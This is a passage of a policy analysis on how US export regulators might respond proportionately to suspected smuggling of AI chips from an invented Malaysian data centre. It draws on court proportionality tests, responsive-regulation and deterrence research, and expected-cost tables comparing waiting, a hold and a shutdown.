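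Companies that comply with the controls have had reason to doubt that they are enforced. Tech Times describes an 18-month gap in which Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have bought Blackwell chips without licences. Some officials deny that the gap existed, but that is little more reassuring to a company that turned such customers away. The delivery of GB300s to Megaspeed five months after Nvidia had stopped its own sales gave similar cause for doubt. In the Senate Banking Committee's letter, lawmakers complained that BIS's activities "appear to have ground to a halt".

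BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* reports penalties of about $324 million for 2025. Large fines show that breaking the rules can be expensive, but they are a poor guide to whether enforcement is consistent, since one large case can account for most of a year's total. Fines also leave out the companies that BIS investigated and cleared. BIS usually makes no public statement about these companies, even if the press has already named them. Publishing the number of inquiries opened, cleared and still pending each year would help companies judge whether BIS acts too often or too rarely.

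## Choosing a proportionate response

A proportionate response is no more severe than the strength of the evidence and the harm at stake justify. Officials deciding whether to close a data centre need a more exact standard. Courts have developed tests for judging government restrictions, and researchers have studied whether regulators get better results by persuading companies or by threatening them. Hardly any of this work concerns AI chips, but it considerably narrows the choice of response.

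### Three tests from the courts

Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere ask whether a measure that restricts someone's rights serves its aim, whether a milder measure would also serve it, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. British judges also ask whether the aim is important enough to justify restricting rights at all, which is rarely in dispute with AI chips. American courts do not generally review export decisions this way, so BIS can use these tests to guide its decisions, but a company could not enforce them.

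One British case resembles chip enforcement. In October 2009 the Treasury restricted the access of Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, to the UK's financial markets because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The bank had served two organisations involved in those programmes, but a judge found that it had not known of their involvement and had conscientiously run procedures to avoid serving such clients, according to UK Human Rights Blog (2013).

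In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), five of the UK Supreme Court's nine judges found the restriction itself unjustified, and six found the procedure unfair. By then the Treasury was describing the bank mainly as an unwitting participant. Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles* explains that this weakened the Treasury's case because criminals could misuse any international bank in the same way, which left no good reason to single out this one.

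The requirement that a measure serve its aim is easy to meet, because the measure only has to advance the aim logically. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) notes that Lord Reed, one of the judges, also warned courts not to take the search for a milder measure too far. Somebody can nearly always imagine a slightly milder option, and officials need some room to choose.

Suppose officials want to close the invented Malaysian site, where 200 H100s are still missing and 18,900 are running. Closing it would serve the aim, because guards could lock the building and stop more chips from leaving. But officials could get much of the same protection by forbidding removals and sealing the servers, and a month's closure would cost several times what the missing chips are worth. Closure therefore looks disproportionate unless officials have reason to fear harm much greater than the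 value of the chips.

The Bank Mellat judgment also shows the risk of treating similar companies inconsistently. If ten operators in Malaysia have similar gaps and officials restrict only one, the officials need a reason specific to that company.

### Persuade first, then escalate

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who also studied the Australian nursing homes, argued that regulators should adjust their severity to how a company behaves. They drew the options as a pyramid, with explanation and persuasion at the wide base, warning letters and civil penalties above that, and criminal penalties and the loss of a licence at the top. The regulator moves up when a company does not respond and back down when it does. On this theory, persuasion works partly because everyone knows that the regulator can and will use the sanctions at the top.

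For chips, the mildest response would be a request for records, and the most severe would be an Entity List entry or prosecution. The theory assumes that most companies are willing to comply. This is reasonable for established cloud companies, but not for a shell company that smugglers created for one order.

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, noted that researchers had rarely tested the theory of responsive regulation as a whole. Van der Heijden (2020), in *Responsive regulation in practice*, searched more than 1,000 articles and found 30 that had directly assessed it, covering 24 cases. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference or the result depended on how officials applied it. Half of the favourable results were reported without numbers, so there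 is no good evidence of an average advantage.

One of the successes involved Florida businesses that evaded sales tax or kept the tax they had collected. *Enhanced enforcement outcomes through a responsive regulation approach to sales tax enforcement* (Christian, 2017) describes how officials worked closely with these businesses and put off harsher penalties for those that cooperated. Tax revenue rose substantially, according to van der Heijden.

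In *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, Mascini and Van Wijk (2009) found that responsive regulation requires inspectors to recognise which enforcement style suits a company, be able to use it, and control its side effects. Companies tended to see the Dutch inspectors as harsher than the inspectors meant to be. A small cloud company in Johor could easily misread a polite letter from BIS in the same way, so BIS should explain what it will do next if the company answers and if it does not.

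The best quantitative evidence for escalation comes from American air pollution rules, under which repeat offenders face more inspections and higher fines. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2019), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, give the example of a Texas oil refinery that became a "high priority violator" after a leak in 2011. The next year, regulators charged it double the usual fine for a fairly minor release. The refinery left the category in 2013, after investing in better equipment.

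Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) built a model from more than 2.5 million quarterly records of industrial plants and used it to simulate enforcement without escalation. They estimated that pollution damage would be 164% higher if total fines stayed the same, and that keeping damage constant would take 519% more in fines. These estimates come from simulations, not an experiment. Servers, unlike refineries, may also be moved while the regulator is still escalating.

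### Make the offence unprofitable

The economist Gary Becker started from a less trusting view in a 1968 article, reprinted as Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with their time and money. For a company that cares only about its average profit, a fine deters if

p × F > G

where *p* is the chance that officials catch the company and make it pay, *F* is the fine, and *G* is the gain from the offence. The usual maximum civil fine for an export violation is twice the value of the transaction, *V*. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is 0.1 × 2V = 0.2V. It therefore deters only if the gain is below 20% of the transaction's value.

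If the Malaysian company bought its 25 missing servers for $5 million and sold them to a Chinese buyer for $6 million, it gained $1 million, or 17% of the sale price. The expected fine is $1.2 million, just enough to deter the company. If the buyer paid $8 million, the gain would be $3 million and the expected fine only $1.6 million. The chance of detection would then have to be almost 19% to deter the company.

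Delay weakens the threat further. If the company pays the fine four years later and discounts future money by 10% a year, the expected fine of $1.2 million is worth only about $820,000 today, which is less than the profit from even the less profitable sale.

An established operator risks losing business as well as paying a fine. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the site's remaining H100s could earn about $414 million a year. If a tenth of that is profit, a 10% chance of losing one year's business adds $4.1 million to the company's expected loss, more than it gained from either sale. A shell company has no such business to protect, so the threat of losing a licence best deters the companies that are least likely to smuggle.

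In the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine. But Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment. If that holds for chip smugglers, spending on inspections may deter them more than raising a maximum fine that few expect to pay. But Becker wanted to minimise the total loss to society, including the costs of policing and punishment, so some offences would not be worth preventing.

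Studies of businesses partly support deterrence. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills took notice.

In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey and Simpson (2016) combined 58 studies of corporate crime. Neither laws nor punishments had a significant effect on their own. Regulatory policies such as inspections reduced offending by companies, but not consistently across all types of study. Combining several measures worked most reliably. Corporate crime is a very broad category, so these results may not apply exactly to smuggling, but they suggest that BIS should not expect large fines to make up for a shortage of inspectors.

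### Severity at the start, or later

One reason to act severely at once is that missing chips can be put to use quickly. The invented site lost 25 servers in one night, enough to complete a training run at the draft superintelligence treaty's limit in 60 days. Nobody can recall a trained model once its owner has copied it. If a regulator always begins with a letter, smugglers can also predict how much time they have before it takes stronger action.

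Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) notes that a regulator with a soft reputation is likely to undermine compliance across an industry, and that officials may need to "go hard, go early" where the rule of law is weak. Persuasion also works better when the regulator and the firm expect to deal with each other again, and a smuggler's front company does not expect that. According to van der Heijden, local officials in China's Jiangsu province enforced new energy-efficiency rules strictly at first, then became more flexible once they knew which firms were willing to comply.

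False alarms are the first reason for graduated action. Most of the operators flagged in the earlier example were honest, so severe measures against all of them would mostly hit the wrong companies and discourage others from reporting gaps. America's Environmental Protection Agency had a similar problem before 1995, when regulators severely penalised several companies that had discovered their own violations. It responded with a policy of reducing penalties for companies that disclose violations and correct them.

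Regulators may prefer easy cases, so the harshest penalties do not necessarily fall on the worst offenders. An established cloud company with full records and an American lawyer is much easier to punish than a reseller whose only address is a mailbox.

Much of the argument for severe early measures only supports acting quickly. Within hours, officials can forbid an operator to move chips out of a building, and an honest operator loses little by it. They can then take a few weeks to establish the facts before doing anything more drastic. This compromise fails if officials suspect that the remaining chips are being used for a forbidden training run, because they then have to stop the computation.

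### A decision table

Van der Heijden found that inspectors need written guidance or training to use this much discretion consistently. The table below is one way to provide it, based on the evidence of diversion, the amount of computing power missing, the operator's cooperation, and how easily officials could undo the measure. The dividing line of 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, comes from the November 2026 rule on rentals, but a regulator could choose another.

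| Evidence | Less than 12 million TPP missing | 12 million TPP or more missing | If the operator withholds answers or access | Limit on the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside records and checks account for every chip | Correct the records | Correct the records and recount within three months | Warning letter and an early recount | Officials can undo it at almost no cost |
| A gap remains and nobody has explained it by the deadline | Forbid removals and inspect within two weeks | Also stop deliveries and inspect within three days | Stop deliveries whatever the amount | Expires after 30 days |
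| Independent evidence contradicts the operator | Suspend licences and stop deliveries | Temporary denial order | Temporary denial order whatever the amount | Reversible, with an expiry date |
| Investigators have confirmed diversion | Denial order and civil penalty | Also consider the Entity List | Also consider prosecution of those responsible | Permanent measures allowed after a fair hearing |

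Officials find the row first and then set the amount. Poor cooperation can make the measure stricter, but it does not move the case to a lower row, because a company may refuse to answer on a lawyer's advice or to protect its customers. Good cooperation should lead to milder treatment, such as shorter holds and lower fines. In a serious case, prosecutors may still charge a cooperative company's employees.

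The third row roughly follows the legal test for a temporary denial order, which BIS can seek only to prevent an imminent violation. The federal regulation *Temporary denials* (eCFR) lets BIS argue that future violations are likely because the suspected one is significant, deliberate, covert or likely to recur "rather than technical or negligent". An unexplained gap probably wouldn't meet that standard, but a false story about repairs might.

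### The 500 missing chips, three times

Investigators have traced 300 of the 500 chips missing from the invented site. The three cases below differ only in what happens to the other 200, which are H100s with a combined TPP of about 3.2 million.

**The paperwork turns up.** The company finds a receipt for 25 servers from a second repair shop. An official calls the shop, using a number from a public directory rather than the one on the receipt. An inspector then visits and tests a sample of the chips with a signed challenge, which all of them answer. The company corrects its records within two weeks and starts logging each server that leaves. A warning letter would be reasonable if the company has made the same mistake before, but there is no case for a fine.

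**The company lets inspectors in but cannot or will not tell them where the servers went.** Officials bar any chips from leaving the site and, because the company has not answered, also stop new deliveries. In Malaysia, they could do this through licence conditions and the local permit for moving American AI chips.

The company's silence may also break the law. The 2018 export control act, which the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces, requires anyone who has made a statement to the Commerce Department about a licence to report any material change immediately, in writing. If the company had declared that the servers were at this site, it should have reported their disappearance in August.

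**Investigators confirm diversion.** Ten of the 25 servers turn up in Shenzhen, where their chips respond to a signed challenge. BIS can now seek a denial order and a civil penalty, though the act requires notice and the opportunity for a hearing before a fine. Prosecutors still have to find out who was responsible. A warehouse manager who sold the servers and deceived the company deserves a different response from a chief executive who arranged the sale. Other customers are still using 18,900 chips lawfully, so officials should post outside guards at the doors before they consider switching the site off.

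### What waiting, a hold and a shutdown would cost

The second case is the hardest, because officials have to decide what to do without knowing whether the company is diverting chips. They can compare the expected costs of three options over the next month: waiting, a hold on chips entering or leaving the site, and a complete shutdown. All the inputs below are assumptions.

- If the company is diverting chips and nobody intervenes, another 1,000 leave during the month.
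- Each diverted chip does $100,000 worth of harm, roughly three times its price. The total is $100 million.
- The hold costs $2 million in inspectors' time and delayed deliveries, and prevents 60% of the diversion.
- The shutdown costs $34 million in lost rentals and prevents all of it.

If *p* is the probability that the company is diverting chips, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

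- Waiting: 100p
- Hold: 2 + 40p
- Shutdown: 34

The hold has a lower expected loss than waiting when *p* is above 3.3% (2 + 40*p* < 100*p*). The shutdown has a lower expected loss than the hold when *p* is above 80% (2 + 40*p* > 34).

| Probability of diversion | Where the figure comes from | Waiting | Hold | Shutdown | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Any operator, before the count | $2 million | $2.8 million | $34 million | Waiting |
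| 14% | The operator cannot explain a large gap | $14 million | $7.6 million | $34 million | Hold |
| 77% | The repair firm also denies its story | $77 million | $32.8 million | $34 million | Hold, barely |
| 95% | Close to confirmation | $95 million | $40 million | $34 million | Shutdown |

The probabilities in the first three rows come from the earlier example of 1,000 operators. A company that offers no explanation belongs in the second row, so the hold is the best choice by a wide margin. At 77%, the hold and the shutdown are almost equally good, and small changes in the assumptions could change which is better.

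The dollar figure for harm is the weakest input because nobody has a good way to price the damage from a smuggled chip. The next table varies one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | The hold beats waiting above | The shutdown beats the hold above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 80% |
| Each diverted chip does $10,000 of harm | 33% | Never |
| Each diverted chip does $1 million of harm | 0.3% | 8% |
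| The hold prevents 90% of the diversion | 2.2% | Never |
| Only half the chips are rented out, so a shutdown costs $17 million | 3.3% | 37.5% |

People who disagree about how dangerous smuggled chips are will therefore disagree about the right response, even if they accept the same evidence. Someone who puts the harm at $1 million per chip should favour a shutdown when the probability of guilt is 14%, even though the company is probably honest. Someone who puts it at $10,000 should not even impose a hold at that probability. Officials should publish their estimate of the harm so that others can challenge it separately from the evidence.

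Improving the hold is often better than closing the site. Suppose outside guards and daily counts raise the cost of the hold to $5 million but prevent 90% of the diversion. Even if diversion is certain, the expected cost is $15 million, less than half the cost of a shutdown. This calculation addresses the court's question about milder measures.

The calculation leaves out two things that also favour the hold. The first is that a shutdown damages customers' research and makes the operator less willing to report future gaps. The second is that the choice isn't final. Officials can impose a hold today and close the site next week if the evidence gets worse, but if they close it now, they cannot give customers back a lost month.

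### Keeping a temporary hold temporary

Such a hold is an interim measure, a temporary and reversible restriction that officials impose while they establish the facts. Holds on all 114 flagged operators in the earlier example could cost the 98 honest ones and their customers up to $196 million if every site were this large. Honest operators and their customers need protection from holds that are mistaken or last too long.

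The rules on temporary denial orders are a useful starting point. BIS must describe the imminent violation in the order and explain why it acted without a hearing. BIS must request any renewal at least 20 days before the order expires, and the company can then object in writing and ask for a hearing. But officials can renew an order repeatedly, so a temporary measure can last for years.

A hold on chips rests on weaker evidence than a denial order, so it should be much shorter than the order's 180 days. Thirty days should be enough to visit the site, call the repair shops and check the serial numbers. Officials should be able to extend the hold once, for another 30 days, if they have new evidence or the operator has caused the delay. After that, they should either meet the higher standard for a denial order or let the chips move.

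Officials should give their reasons in writing on the first day and list the serial numbers of the missing chips, so the operator knows what to look for. Investigators may have to withhold some evidence, such as an informant's name. The Bank Mellat case involved special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who can examine secret evidence on behalf of someone who is not allowed to see it. Similar advocates could test the evidence against a chip operator without exposing the informant.

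The British judges also objected that the Treasury had given Bank Mellat no notice and no chance to respond before it acted. Advance notice of a hold would give a smuggler time to empty the racks, so it makes more sense to hear the operator within three working days after the hold begins.

An appeal should not suspend the hold, for the same reason. Under American law, a company can appeal a denial order at any time, but the order stays in force during the appeal. That is fair only if the decision comes quickly, and the judge's deadline of 10 working days does not guarantee it. Federal Register (2026) records an appeal by Hans De Geetere and a company, Knokke-Heist Support Corporation Management, against an order from August 2022. The judges' office received the appeal on 12 February 2026, and the judge made a recommendation 13 weeks later, on 14 May.

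The judge recommended dismissing the appeal as moot because there was no longer a live dispute. Without a renewal, the order would have lapsed in February 2023. But denial orders are public, and a bank or supplier may still hold an expired one against a company. A reviewer of chip holds should therefore be able to rule that a hold was unjustified even after it has ended. The reviewer should also work outside the team that imposed the hold.

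Officials should set the conditions for lifting the hold when they impose it. The simplest is that the missing chips respond from a permitted place to a signed challenge, in which case the hold should end the same day. But an honest company whose chips were stolen may never find them, so it needs another way to get the hold lifted. It could show by a full count that the other 18,900 chips are present, hand over its door logs and camera footage, and accept seals and monthly counts for six months. Officials could then allow deliveries again in small batches, with a count after each.
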